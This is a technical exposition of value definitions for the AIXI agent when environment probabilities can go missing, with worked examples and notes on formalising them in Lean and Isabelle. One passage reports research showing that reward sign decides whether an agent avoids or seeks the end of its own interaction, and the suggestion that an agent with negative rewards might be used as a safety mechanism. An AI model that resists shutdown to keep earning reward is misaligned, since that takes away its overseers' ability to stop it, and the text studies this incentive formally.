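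Normalising before mixing can also give a different result from normalising afterwards. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight. One gives reward 1 with probability 1, and the other gives reward 0 with probability 1/2 and otherwise stops. Their mixture assigns 1/2 to reward 1 and 1/4 to reward 0, which normalise to 2/3 and 1/3. Normalising each hypothesis before mixing assigns 1/2 to each reward.

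Without normalisation, joint AIXI's belief could fail to predict percepts that copy the actions. According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures*, normalising the underlying mixture over sequences lets it learn any computable rule of this kind. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, trace the failure to the missing probability. On some sequences whose even bits copy the odd ones, the share of probability passed on to the next bit doesn't tend to 1. They think this depends on which universal semimeasure one picks. For the normalised predictor, they prove that the sum of the squared errors on the bits fixed by the rule is finite, but the sum of the errors can still grow without limit, though very slowly.

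AIXI's own $\xi$ takes actions as inputs instead of predicting them, and it doesn't need this repair. Bauwens and Kuznetsov note that the sum of the errors stays below a constant for the corresponding kind of predictor.

### The recursive value and the iterative value

The *recursive value* is the earlier series over finite histories, divided by the discount tail. For a history $h$ of $t-1$ cycles, with $H_k$ for the set of histories of length $k$ that begin with $h$ and $p(h'\mid h)$ as before, it is

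$$V^\pi_\nu(h)=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\ \sum_{h'\in H_k}p(h'\mid h)\,\gamma_k\,r_k(h').$$

The *iterative value*, which Hutter used to define AIXI with an infinite lifetime in a 2005 book, is

$$W^\pi_\nu(h)=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\lim_{m\to\infty}\ \sum_{h'\in H_m}p(h'\mid h)\sum_{k=t}^{m}\gamma_k\,r_k(h').$$

The recursive value multiplies each reward by the probability of reaching the cycle in which it arrives, while the iterative value multiplies all the rewards up to time $m$ by the probability of reaching time $m$. Both values are 0 if $\Gamma_t=0$.

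The two value functions are easy to confuse when comparing papers because the notation differs. Leike and Hutter's 2015 paper uses $V$ for the iterative value and $W$ for the recursive one, while Wyeth and Hutter use $V$ for the recursive value.

To compare the two, fix $m$ and collect the terms of $W$ that contain the reward at the end of some $h'\in H_k$. Let $s_m(h')$ be the probability that the interaction continues from $h'$ to time $m$. The sum inside the limit equals

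$$\sum_{k=t}^{m}\ \sum_{h'\in H_k}p(h'\mid h)\,\gamma_k\,r_k(h')\,s_m(h').$$

If the environment is a measure, the probabilities of the next percept always add up to 1. By induction on $m$, every $s_m(h')$ is then 1, so the sum equals the part of $V$'s series up to time $m$. Letting $m$ go to infinity gives $W^\pi_\nu(h)=V^\pi_\nu(h)$.

If the environment can stop, $s_m(h')$ falls as $m$ grows and converges to $s(h')$, the probability that the interaction never stops after $h'$. With bounded rewards, the reward at time $k$ contributes at most a constant times $\gamma_k$, so we can take the limit term by term. The limit in the definition of $W$ therefore exists, and $W$ is the series for $V$ with each term multiplied by $s(h')$. A formal development has to prove this convergence.

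The same factor appears in the recursion for $W$. With $s$ for the probability of never stopping under $\pi$,

$$W^\pi_\nu(ha)=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_e\nu(e\mid ha)\big[\gamma_t\,r(e)\,s(hae)+\Gamma_{t+1}W^\pi_\nu(hae)\big].$$

Without the factor $s(hae)$, this would be the recursion for $V$. The factor makes the contribution of a reward already received depend on what the policy does later. The best plan for the remaining cycles can therefore depend on past rewards, which complicates the question of whether an optimal policy exists.

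The iterative value $W$ does not divide by the probability of survival, as a conditional expectation would, although Leike and Hutter's description of it as conditioning on surviving forever is a helpful intuition. If an environment stops at once with probability 1/2 and otherwise gives a reward of 1 in every cycle, then $W=1/2$, while the expected return given survival is 1.

Before normalising, the values $V$ and $W$ from the start are both integrals of a utility $u$ against $P$, the measure on finite and infinite histories. For an infinite history, $u$ is the return in both cases. For a history that stops, $u$ is the discounted sum of its rewards under $V$ and 0 under $W$.

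Hutter's one-line equation has the iterative form. Its innermost sum includes only programs that print every percept up to cycle $m$. In a game of chess with $m=100$, a program that prints a win at cycle 40 and nothing after it contributes nothing to the value of any action. The recursion for $V_k$, which replaced the dots earlier, counts that win. The two forms therefore define different agents even when the lifetime is finite.

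### An action that pays and then stops

Leike and Hutter show how far apart the two values can be, using an environment where only the first action matters. Action $\alpha$ gives a reward of 1 and ends the interaction. Action $\beta$ gives a small reward $\varepsilon$, and the interaction continues forever with rewards of 0.

With weights $\gamma_t=2^{-t}$, the first reward carries half of the total weight. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ the values are:

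| First action | $V$ | $W$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$: reward 1, then the end | 0.5 | 0 |
| $\beta$: reward 0.01, then zeros forever | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The sum inside the limit for $\alpha$ is 0.5 at $m=1$ and 0 from $m=2$ on, because no history of two cycles begins with $\alpha$. So $W$ ranks $\beta$ above $\alpha$, however small $\varepsilon$ is, even though $\alpha$ is certain to give more reward than $\beta$ ever gives in total.

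This is a strong argument against $W$ as a formal version of "expected reward". Leike and Hutter prefer the recursive value for its better computability, and decline to argue over whether real environments can end.

### Lost probability as death

Martin and colleagues read the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. A policy chooses an action only after a complete history, which ends in a percept, so if the environment returns no percept, the agent never acts again.

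They compare this with an environment that has an explicit death state. It adds a percept with reward 0, which arrives with probability $\delta_\nu(ha)$ and then repeats forever. They prove that every policy has the same recursive value in both environments. The proof splits histories by whether they contain the extra percept. Those without it keep their old probabilities, and the extra percept always adds 0. By this theorem, $V$ in the Lean encoding is the ordinary expected return of the completed environment, provided that $\bot$ has reward 0.

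That implicit 0 affects what the agent does. If rewards are never negative, an action that is certain to bring no further percepts has value 0, so the agent avoids it whenever another action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, the same action is the best one available. Martin and colleagues conclude that moving the reward range from $[0,1]$ to $[-1,0]$ turns death from the worst outcome into the best. They tentatively suggest using this as a safety mechanism, since an agent with negative rewards would end its own interaction once it became able to. They add that such an agent would pose its own risk.

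The theorem on avoiding death applies only to actions that end the interaction before the next percept. In the pay-and-stop environment, an agent that maximises $V$ takes $\alpha$, because it receives the reward before the interaction ends.

An agent that doesn't know its environment faces a further problem, because it can't observe its own death. Let $\mu$ be an environment that stops with probability 0.1 in each cycle, and let $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ be its normalised version, which never stops and otherwise behaves the same way. Only the environment stopping would be evidence for $\mu$ over $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, and the agent can't learn from that because it no longer exists. Each percept it does receive is more likely under $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, so the weight of $\mu$ relative to $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ is multiplied by 0.9 each cycle. After 20 cycles it has fallen to about 12% of its initial value,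 even if $\mu$ is the true environment.

Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the stopping probability tends to 0 along the actions it takes. They state that this happens with $\mu$-probability 1, which needs correcting before anyone formalises the theorem. In the example, the set of all infinite histories has $\mu$-probability 0, so no statement about the limit can hold with $\mu$-probability 1. Their proof also bounds the prediction error under $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, and that bound supports the same conclusion with $\mu_{\text{norm}}$-probability 1.

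The result doesn't extend to actions that AIXI never tries. In another of their examples, one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. An agent that never jumps gets no evidence against its belief that jumping is fatal.

Wyeth argues in the Alignment Forum post that nobody has sufficiently justified interpreting the missing probability as the agent's chance of death. A program can simulate a world in which something destroys the robot and keep printing the blank images of a broken camera. Another program may stop producing output after a history in which nothing dangerous happened. The missing probability is therefore different from the agent's chance of destruction. A formal definition can still use $\bot$ without deciding what it represents.

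### Lost probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter instead propose interpreting a silent program as one that has stopped making predictions. The missing probability then belongs to some continuation of the history, but the belief doesn't specify which one. A semimeasure $\nu$ describes a set of probability measures, called its *core*, which contains every measure $p$ on infinite histories with $p(A)\ge\nu(A)$ for every event $A$. Informally, each member of the core distributes the probability $L_\nu(x)$ that went missing after $x$ over the infinite continuations of $x$.

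To get a single value from this set, they use the *Choquet integral*. For a bounded function $f\ge0$ on infinite histories, it is

$$\oint f\,d\nu=\int_0^\infty\nu(f\ge b)\,db.$$

When $\nu$ is a measure, the same formula gives the ordinary expectation. If $f$ can be negative, the definition has the additional term $\int_{-\infty}^0[\nu(f\ge b)-\nu(\Omega)]\,db$, where $\Omega$ is the set of all infinite histories.

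Wyeth and Hutter give two equivalent descriptions. The Choquet integral is the smallest expectation of $f$ under any measure in the core. It is also an ordinary integral against $P$, if each history that stops gets the worst value of $f$ among all its infinite continuations:

$$\oint f\,d\nu=\int\underline{f}\,dP,\qquad \underline{f}(x)=\inf_{\omega\text{ begins with }x}f(\omega),\qquad \underline{f}(\omega)=f(\omega)\text{ for infinite }\omega.$$

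In the binary example, let $f$ be the first bit. The event $f\ge b$ has $\nu$-value 1/4 for every $b$ between 0 and 1, so the Choquet integral is 1/4. This equals the expectation when the missing half of the probability is assigned entirely to sequences that begin with 0. Assigning it to sequences that begin with 1 gives 3/4, and normalising $\nu$ gives 1/2.

When $f$ is the discounted return, the Choquet integral can coincide with the recursive value. Wyeth and Hutter's theorem assumes a finite set $\mathcal{R}$ of non-negative rewards that contains 0, and states that

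$$\oint\Big(\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma_tr_t\Big)\,d\nu^\pi=\sum_{t\ge1}\ \sum_{h'\in H_t}\gamma_t\,r_t(h')\,\nu^\pi(h'),$$

where $H_t$ now contains all histories of length $t$. The right side is the recursive value from the start without the factor $1/\Gamma_1$. To see why the two agree, consider a history that stops after $t$ cycles. Its worst continuation has reward 0 forever, so the worst possible return is exactly the sum of the rewards already received, and the recursive value uses the same sum.

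If the smallest possible reward is positive, even the worst continuation adds value, so the Choquet value is higher than $V$ whenever the interaction might stop while some discount weight remains. If rewards can be negative, the worst continuation subtracts value, so the Choquet value is lower than $V$.

The worst case ranges over every continuation that the percept type allows, including those the environment can never produce. Adding an unused reward to the type can therefore change the Choquet value, but not the recursive value, in which impossible percepts have weight 0.

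Ignorance alone doesn't require planning for the worst case. Wyeth and Hutter concede this, and suggest looking for a philosophically justified normalisation instead.

### The perilous environment

Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment shows how much these choices matter. The agent takes action 1 or 2 and receives a reward equal to the action's number. Action 2 stops the interaction with probability 1/2, while action 1 never stops it. The weights are $\gamma_t=2^{-t}$, so $\Gamma_1=1$.

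An agent that always takes action 1 gets a return of 1. An agent that always takes action 2 receives the reward of cycle $t$ with probability $2^{-t}$, so

$$V=\sum_{t\ge1}2^{-t}\cdot2\cdot2^{-t}=2\sum_{t\ge1}4^{-t}=\frac23.$$

This calculation assumes that the interaction stops before the reward arrives, which the verbal description doesn't specify. If it stopped after the reward, the agent would receive the reward in cycle $t$ with probability $2^{-(t-1)}$, and the value would be 4/3. The one-step probabilities remove the ambiguity by giving the percept with reward 2 probability 1/2 after action 2, and every other percept probability 0.

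The iterative value of the risky policy is 0. Its interaction reaches time $m$ with probability $2^{-m}$, and the return by then is less than 2, so the product of the probability and the return tends to 0 as $m$ grows.

For the Choquet value, Wyeth and Hutter say only that it exceeds $V$, since 0 is not a possible reward here. The worst-continuation formula gives the exact number. The risky interaction stops after exactly $t$ rewards with probability $2^{-(t+1)}$, for $t=0,1,2,\ldots$ The rewards received so far are worth $2(1-2^{-t})$. The worst continuation pays 1 in every later cycle, which adds $2^{-t}$, for a total of $2-2^{-t}$. The Choquet value is therefore

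$$\sum_{t\ge0}2^{-(t+1)}\,(2-2^{-t})=2-\frac12\sum_{t\ge0}4^{-t}=2-\frac23=\frac43.$$

The definition gives the same result. Every infinite history has a return of at least 1, so $\nu(f\ge b)=1$ for $b\le1$, which contributes 1. For $b$ between $2-2^{-(n-1)}$ and $2-2^{-n}$, with $n\ge1$, the return is guaranteed to reach $b$ only once $n$ rewards of 2 have arrived. This happens with probability $2^{-n}$, and each interval has length $2^{-n}$, so together the intervals contribute $\sum_{n\ge1}4^{-n}=1/3$.

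| Definition of value | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative value $W$ | 1 | 0 |
| Recursive value $V$ | 1 | 2/3 |
| Choquet value, possible rewards 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Choquet value, possible rewards 1, 2 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Value after normalisation | 1 | 2 |

The environment is the same in every row, yet the ranking of the policies is reversed in the last two rows. Under the recursive value, the agent loses all future reward if the environment stops. Under the Choquet value with possible rewards 1 and 2, the agent is sure of at least 1 in every later cycle even if the environment stops, so action 2 carries no risk compared with action 1. Normalisation removes the possibility of stopping.

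### Adding a constant to every reward

If an environment never stops, adding a constant $d$ to every reward adds $d$ to the normalised value of every policy, so the ranking stays the same. Leike and Hutter note that replacing $r$ by $cr+d$ does not change the optimal policies if the environment is a measure. They allow any real $c$ and $d$, but $c$ must be positive, since a negative $c$ would make the worst policy the best.

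If the environment can stop, the constant counts only in cycles that the agent reaches. The recursive value from the start then changes by $c\,D^\pi$, where

$$D^\pi=\frac{1}{\Gamma_1}\sum_{k\ge1}\gamma_k\cdot\Pr(\text{the interaction reaches a percept in cycle }k).$$

This is the expected share of the discount weight that the agent lives to use, and it depends on the policy. In the perilous environment it is 1 for the safe policy and $\sum_k2^{-k}\cdot2^{-k}=1/3$ for the risky one. Their values become $1+c$ and $2/3+c/3$:

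| Constant $c$ | Possible rewards | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| −1/2 | 1/2 and 3/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| −1 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| −2 | −1 and 0 | −1 | 0 |

The ranking changes at $c=-1/2$, while both rewards are still positive. So Martin and colleagues' reversal doesn't require negative rewards. It happens once the rewards are lowered enough that surviving is worth less than the extra reward for taking risks.

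The Choquet value does not have this problem. Adding $c$ to every reward raises the normalised return of every infinite history by $c$, so it also raises the smallest expectation over the core by $c$. In the perilous environment, the two Choquet values become $1+c$ and $4/3+c$. At $c=-1$ the possible rewards are 0 and 1, so Wyeth and Hutter's theorem applies, and the Choquet value of 1/3 equals the recursive value in the table.

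The recursive value changes because the reward for $\bot$ stays at 0 while all the other rewards shift. A formal definition can make that reward an explicit parameter $d$. Adding the same constant to $d$ and every other reward then preserves the ranking. Setting $d=0$ gives the recursive value, and setting $d$ to the smallest possible reward gives the Choquet value. No fixed $d$ gives the iterative value in general, because $W$ also cancels rewards the agent received before the stop. In the original perilous environment, the risky policy has value $2/3+2d/3$, so it beats the safe one exactly when $d$ exceeds 1/2.

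## Maximising and averaging without a last step

With a finite lifetime, a recursion computes the best expected reward by starting after the last cycle, where no reward remains, and working backwards. With an infinite lifetime, a summable discount keeps the value finite, but the recursion has no last cycle to start from. A formaliser can instead define the value as the limit of the best value up to cycle $m$ as $m$ grows, as the supremum of the values of all policies, or as a function that satisfies the recursive equation. They then have to prove that the other two definitions agree with the one they chose.

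For the recursive value $V$, all three agree if the sets of actions and percepts are finite, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the discount weights have a finite sum. For the iterative value $W$, in which a stop cancels earlier rewards, the first two still agree, but the proof is different and gives no error bound.

### Three definitions of the best value

The definitions are simpler before we divide by the discount tail $\Gamma_t$. Let $\nu$ be an environment and $h$ a history of $t-1$ cycles, so the next reward arrives at time $t$. Let $J^\pi(h)=\Gamma_tV^\pi_\nu(h)$ be the expected discounted sum of rewards from time $t$ onwards.

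The first definition ignores all rewards after cycle $m$:

$$J_m(h)=0\ \text{ if }t>m,\qquad J_m(h)=\max_{a}\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid ha)\big[\gamma_t\,r(e)+J_m(hae)\big]\ \text{ if }t\le m.$$

The best value is then $\lim_{m\to\infty}J_m(h)$. In Lean, $J_m$ can be defined by recursion on the number of cycles left before the cut-off, which falls by one at each call.

The second definition, $\sup_\pi J^\pi(h)$, is the closest to the words "highest expected reward", and Leike and Hutter define the optimal value this way. Lean's library sets the supremum of an unbounded set of real numbers to 0, so the definition needs a lemma that $J^\pi(h)\le\Gamma_t$ for every policy.

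The third definition asks for a function $F$ on histories that satisfies, for every $h$,

$$F(h)=\max_{a}\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid ha)\big[\gamma_t\,r(e)+F(hae)\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0\le F(h)\le\Gamma_t.$$

The first condition is the *Bellman equation*. Lean rejects it as an ordinary recursive definition because computing $F(h)$ calls $F$ on longer and longer histories without terminating. We can instead state it as a property and prove that exactly one function has it.

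Without the second condition, the solution isn't unique. If the environment never stops and $F$ solves the Bellman equation, then so does $F+c$ for any constant $c$. The constant acts like a reward that is always expected in the next cycle but never received. The bound excludes it because $\Gamma_t$ tends to 0, so the bound serves the same purpose as the starting value 0 in the finite recursion.

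### Why they agree

The proof has four steps.

1. An extra cycle can only add reward, so $J_m(h)\le J_{m+1}(h)$. Also, $J_m(h)$ is at most $\gamma_t+\cdots+\gamma_m$, which is at most $\Gamma_t$. The limit therefore exists.
2. For a fixed $m$, backward induction shows that $J_m(h)$ is the highest expected reward up to cycle $m$ that any policy can get. The later rewards add between 0 and $\Gamma_{m+1}$ to the total of any policy. Hence
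$$J_m(h)\ \le\ \sup_\pi J^\pi(h)\ \le\ J_m(h)+\Gamma_{m+1}.$$
Since $\Gamma_{m+1}$ tends to 0, the limit equals the supremum.
3. Let $m$ go to infinity on both sides of the recursion for $J_m$. The maximum and the sum have finitely many terms, so the limit passes through them. The limit therefore satisfies the Bellman equation, and it lies between 0 and $\Gamma_t$ by step 1.
4. Let $F$ be any function that meets both conditions. At a history of $m$ cycles, $J_m$ is 0 and $F$ is between 0 and $\Gamma_{m+1}$, so $F$ exceeds $J_m$ by at most $\Gamma_{m+1}$. Going back one cycle averages this gap with probabilities that add up to at most 1, so the gap can't grow. Hence $J_m(h)\le F(h)\le J_m(h)+\Gamma_{m+1}$ for every $m$, and $F(h)$ is the limit.

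No step needs the percept probabilities to add up to exactly 1, so the result covers AIXI's belief $\xi$.

As an example, take the perilous environment with its rewards halved to fit between 0 and 1. Action 1 gives 1/2 and is safe. Action 2 gives 1, but with probability 1/2 the environment stops before the reward arrives. With weights $2^{-t}$, let $v_n$ be the best normalised value when only the next $n$ rewards count. Then $v_0=0$ and

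$$v_n=\max\big(\tfrac14+\tfrac12v_{n-1},\ \tfrac14+\tfrac14v_{n-1}\big),$$

where the first entry belongs to the safe action. The values are 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, with limit 1/2. The actions tie when one cycle is left, and the safe one is better whenever more remain. The policy that always takes the safe action earns exactly 1/2, and $v=1/2$ is the only number that solves $v=\max(\tfrac14+\tfrac12v,\tfrac14+\tfrac14v)$. But the function $\tfrac12+2^t$ also solves the Bellman equation for normalised values. It is the postponed payment again, which grows without limit when divided by $\Gamma_t$.

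A formaliser who copies the usual one-line formula instead of the recursion will get something else. Leike writes the best value up to a horizon with all the maxima and sums in front. With $m$ as the last cycle and before normalising, the line is

$$\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\ \sum_{k=t}^{m}\gamma_k\,r_k\prod_{i=t}^{k}\nu(e_i\mid h_{<i}a_i).$$

The probability multiplying the reward $r_k$ covers only percepts up to cycle $k$, but the formula still sums that term over all later percepts, so with $|\mathcal{E}|$ possible percepts it counts the reward $|\mathcal{E}|^{m-k}$ times. In the two-cycle example with actions L and R and three possible rewards, it gives L the value 2.2 instead of 1.2. It can also reverse a decision, because a reward of 0.4 now and nothing later scores 1.2, while nothing now and a reward of 1 later scores 1.

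Leike says one can let $m$ go to infinity to get the infinite-horizon value, but the literal expression usually grows without limit. A proof in Leike and Hutter has the same slip. The slip doesn't affect their conclusions, because the intended meaning is clear. The recursion prevents it by placing each reward directly behind the sum over its own percept.

### How far ahead is far enough

Dividing the inequality in step 2 by $\Gamma_t$ gives the *truncation bound*. If $V^*_m(h)$ is the best normalised value when rewards after cycle $m$ don't count, then

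$$0\ \le\ V^*_\nu(h)-V^*_m(h)\ \le\ \frac{\Gamma_{m+1}}{\Gamma_t}.$$

An environment that gives a reward of 1 in every cycle attains the bound, so no tighter bound holds in general. Leike proves the bound for the value of a fixed policy, with $\Gamma_m$ in place of $\Gamma_{m+1}$ because the last reward counted there is at time $m-1$.

For a look-ahead of $n$ cycles, set $m=t+n-1$. With weights $2^{-t}$, the bound is $2^{-n}$ at every age. With weights $1/(t(t+1))$, it is $t/(t+n)$.

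| Cycles ahead $n$ | $\gamma_t=2^{-t}$, any $t$ | $\gamma_t=1/(t(t+1))$, $t=1$ | $\gamma_t=1/(t(t+1))$, $t=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.008 | 0.125 | 0.93 |
| 99 | less than $10^{-29}$ | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 9,900 | practically 0 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

By the same bound, an agent that computes the best plan up to cycle $m$ and follows it to the end loses at most $\Gamma_{m+1}/\Gamma_t$, whatever it does afterwards. The bound doesn't cover an agent that keeps moving the cut-off and replanning, as the agent that never cashed in did.

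Leike adds that planning to the $\varepsilon$-effective horizon loses strictly less than $\varepsilon$. A proof assistant would reject this, because with weights $2^{-t}$ and $\varepsilon=1/2$, the effective horizon is one cycle, and the loss is exactly 1/2 in the environment that always gives a reward of 1. The claim is correct if "less than" is changed to "at most", or if the horizon is defined with a strict inequality.

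### Where the contraction argument fails

Textbooks usually use a different method to prove that the Bellman equation has a unique solution. They treat its right side as an operator that turns one function into another, and look for a *fixed point*, a function that the operator leaves unchanged. The distance between two bounded functions is the largest difference between their values at the same input. An operator is a *contraction* if it multiplies every distance by at most some fixed $\lambda<1$. By Banach's theorem, a contraction has exactly one fixed point, and applying it repeatedly to any starting function converges to that fixed point.

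For normalised values, the operator is

$$(TF)(h)=\max_a\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_e\nu(e\mid ha)\big[\gamma_t\,r(e)+\Gamma_{t+1}F(hae)\big].$$

If two functions differ by at most $d$ everywhere, their images under $T$ differ at $h$ by at most $d\,\Gamma_{t+1}/\Gamma_t$. With weights $\gamma^t$, the ratio is $\gamma$ at every time, so $T$ is a contraction. With weights $1/(t(t+1))$, the ratio is $t/(t+1)$, which tends to 1, so no contraction factor $\lambda < 1$ works for all $t$.

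Applying $T$ many times doesn't help. Suppose the environment always gives a reward of 1, so that the true value is 1, and start from the function 0. After $n$ applications, the error at time $t$ is $t/(t+n)$. At each history the error tends to 0 as $n$ grows, but for every $n$ it is arbitrarily close to 1 at late enough histories. The functions therefore converge at each history but not uniformly, whereas Banach's theorem would give uniform convergence.

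The problem is common among discount functions. Leike's table lists three kinds with an infinite horizon: geometric weights, powers $t^{-\beta}$ with $\beta>1$, and $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$. The ratio $\Gamma_{t+1}/\Gamma_t$ tends to 1 for the last two. The contraction argument can work for non-geometric weights, since some power of $T$ is a contraction whenever the effective horizon is bounded. But the argument excludes horizons that grow with the agent's age, which Hutter prefers.

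The proof works with unnormalised values. Let $B$ be the operator on the right side of the Bellman equation for $F$, without division by $\Gamma_t$. It isn't a contraction either, because adding a constant to $F$ can add the same constant to $BF$. But if $0\le F(h)\le\Gamma_t$ for every $h$, then $BF$ satisfies the same bound, because $\gamma_t+\Gamma_{t+1}=\Gamma_t$. After $n$ applications of $B$ to any two functions within these bounds, the results differ at $h$ by at most $\Gamma_{t+n}$, because they depend on the original functions only through their values $n$ cycles later. This is at most $\Gamma_{n+1}$ for every history, so the convergence is uniform. For the weights $1/(t(t+1))$, the bound is $1/(n+1)$, which tends to 0 as the proof requires, though more slowly than any geometric sequence.

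Dividing the difference at time $t$ by a weight $w_t$ when measuring distance does not let us use Banach's theorem in every environment. For $B$ to be a contraction in all of them, $w_t$ would have to shrink at least geometrically. But in the environment that always gives a reward of 1, the unnormalised value is $1/t$, and dividing it by such a $w_t$ gives an unbounded function. The true value would then be infinitely far from the function 0, where the iteration starts.

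### The iterative value has no truncation bound

Let $I^\pi_m(h)$ be the sum inside the limit that defines the iterative value, so that $W^\pi_\nu(h)=\lim_{m\to\infty}I^\pi_m(h)/\Gamma_t$. This sum counts rewards only along histories that reach cycle $m$.

Truncation can fail badly in a slightly modified pay-and-stop environment. Action $\alpha$ gives a reward of 1, then zeros, and the environment stops after cycle 10. Action $\beta$ gives 0.01 and then zeros forever. With weights $2^{-t}$, truncating at any cycle up to 10 gives $\alpha$ a value of 0.5 and $\beta$ a value of 0.005. Truncating at cycle 11 or later gives $\alpha$ a value of 0, because no history that begins with $\alpha$ lasts that long.

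The best value up to cycle 10 is therefore 0.5, and the best value in the limit is 0.005. The truncation bound would allow an error of $2^{-10}$, about 0.001, but the actual error is 0.495. If the environment stops after cycle 1,000 instead, a look-ahead of 1,000 cycles has the same error. No bound that depends only on the weights and the depth can hold for $W$, because a late stop can cancel an early reward. For this reason, Leike and Hutter truncate the iterative value at the effective horizon only for environments that never stop.

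They define the best iterative value as $\sup_\pi W^\pi_\nu(h)$ but write it in general as $\lim_m\max_\pi I^\pi_m(h)/\Gamma_t$. Exchanging the limit and the maximum needs a proof, because it can fail when there are infinitely many actions. Suppose the agent names a number $n$ in the first cycle, gets a reward of 1, and the environment stops after cycle $n$. For every $m$, some policy gets the reward and reaches cycle $m$, so the limit of the maxima is $\gamma_1$. But the environment eventually stops under every policy, so $W=0$ for all of them.

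With finitely many actions and percepts, the exchange is valid from any fixed starting history $h$. With $H_m$ and $p(h'\mid h)$ as in the definition of $W$, the proof gives each surviving history a bonus equal to the most it could still earn:

$$u_m(\pi)=\sum_{h'\in H_m}p(h'\mid h)\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{m}\gamma_k\,r_k(h')+\Gamma_{m+1}\Big].$$

1. The bonus adds at most $\Gamma_{m+1}$, which tends to 0. So $u_m$ and $I_m$ have the same limit for each policy, and their maxima over policies have the same limit too.
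2. As $m$ grows, $u_m(\pi)$ never rises. One more cycle replaces $\Gamma_{m+1}$ with $\gamma_{m+1}r_{m+1}+\Gamma_{m+2}$, which is no larger, and the probability of surviving can only fall.
3. The maxima $\max_\pi u_m(\pi)$ therefore fall towards a limit $c$, and each is at least $c$. So for each $m$ some policy has $u_m(\pi)\ge c$, and by step 2 that policy also has $u_j(\pi)\ge c$ for every earlier $j$.
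4. The number $u_m(\pi)$ depends only on the policy's decisions in cycles $t$ to $m$, and there are finitely many ways to make them. One way of making the decisions for cycle $t$ must therefore occur among the policies from step 3 for infinitely many $m$. Fix it, and repeat the argument for cycle $t+1$, and so on. The result is one policy $\pi^*$ with $u_m(\pi^*)\ge c$ for every $m$.
5. The limit of $u_m(\pi^*)$ is at least $c$. No policy has a higher limit, since $u_m(\pi)$ is at most the maximum for each $m$. So the limit of the maxima equals the best limit.

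Randomising can't raise any of the maxima, so the proof only needs deterministic policies. Step 4 is a compactness argument. Lattimore and Hutter put the same idea in topological terms for environments that never stop. They define the distance between two policies as $e^{-T}$, where $T$ is the first time they differ, and show that the set of policies is compact. The value is a continuous function of the policy, so it has a maximum by the extreme value theorem.

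That version doesn't carry over to $W$ unchanged, because $W$ isn't continuous. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 in the first cycle, and the environment stops when the agent presses a button. Policies that press it at cycle 10, 100, 1,000 and so on approach the policy that never presses it. They all have $W=0$, but their limit has $W=\gamma_1/\Gamma_1$. This upward jump at the limit isn't a problem for maximisation. No environment stops only after infinitely many cycles, so the value can't jump downwards.

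$W$ differs in the same way from the utilities that Wyeth and Hutter allow. They require a utility $u$ to be continuous, meaning that for every infinite history, the utilities of all continuations of its first $n$ cycles, finite or infinite, approach the utility of the history itself as $n$ grows. The discounted sum of the rewards received is continuous, because everything after cycle $m$ changes it by at most $\Gamma_{m+1}$. The utility for $W$ is not continuous, because it drops to 0 for any continuation that stops, however late.

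Their definition also needs a correction. They say that this notion of continuity comes from the topology generated by the sets $\langle x\rangle$, where $\langle x\rangle$ contains the finite and infinite sequences that begin with $x$. In that topology, the only open set containing the empty history is the whole space, so every continuous function is constant. Their formula is correct, and it matches the topology in which the set containing only a given finite history is also open.

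The Bellman equation is no use as a definition of the best $W$, because the best continuation can depend on past rewards.

### Machine-checked Markov decision processes

These proofs can build on several libraries that contain the theory of *Markov decision processes*, which are environments where the next state depends only on the current state and action.

The most complete formalisation discussed here is in Isabelle. *Markov Decision Processes with Rewards* (Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, 2026) builds on Hölzl's formalisation. Its policies take the list of past state–action pairs and the current state, and return a distribution over actions. The library derives the distribution over infinite sequences from the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem. It defines the value of a policy as the limit of its expected discounted reward over $n$ steps, and the optimal value as the supremum over all history-dependent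 policies.

It then proves that the Bellman operator is a contraction, that its only fixed point is the optimal value, and that applying it repeatedly to any bounded function converges to that value. Together, these results show that the three definitions of the best value are equivalent when the discount factor is constant. It also proves that if every state has finitely many available actions, there is an optimal policy that is deterministic and *stationary*, meaning that it chooses its action from the current state alone.

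In *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration*, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2024) reused Isabelle's theory for processes whose states assign values to a finite list of variables. They verified an algorithm that approximates the best policy without listing every state, and extracted a program that runs on benchmark problems. They also found an apparent oversight in the published algorithm, where a definition listing the variables that a function depends on omits those that affect the default action.

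The CertRL project proved in Rocq that value iteration and policy iteration find optimal policies for processes with finitely many states. Its proofs also depend on the contraction property.

Lean has less of this theory. *Formalizing Markov Decision Processes in Lean* describes MDPLib, a library for processes with finitely many states and actions. It avoids Mathlib's measure theory so that all its definitions can run as programs on rational numbers. It has a type of histories and a formula for the number of histories of each length, $S\cdot(S\cdot A)^t$ for $S$ states and $A$ actions, but the proof of the formula is incomplete. Its listed contents include expectations, quantiles and measures of financial risk, but no value function, discounting or Bellman operator.

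### Histories as states

AIXI's environments are Markov decision processes if each finite history counts as a state, but not if each percept does, since the next percept can depend on the whole past. With histories as states, taking action $a$ in state $h$ leads to state $hae$ with probability $\nu(e\mid ha)$, and no state recurs. The table compares these libraries' hypotheses with AIXI's recursive value.

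| Hypothesis | With histories as states |
|---|---|
| Countably many states and actions | Holds, because finite sequences over finite sets are countable |
| At least one and at most finitely many actions in each state | Holds |
| The reward is a bounded function of state and action | Holds for the expected next reward, $\sum_e\nu(e\mid ha)\,r(e)$ |
| Transition probabilities add up to 1 | Fails for $\xi$, but holds after adding a stopped state |
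| One constant discount factor below 1 | Holds for geometric weights only |
| Finitely many states | Fails |

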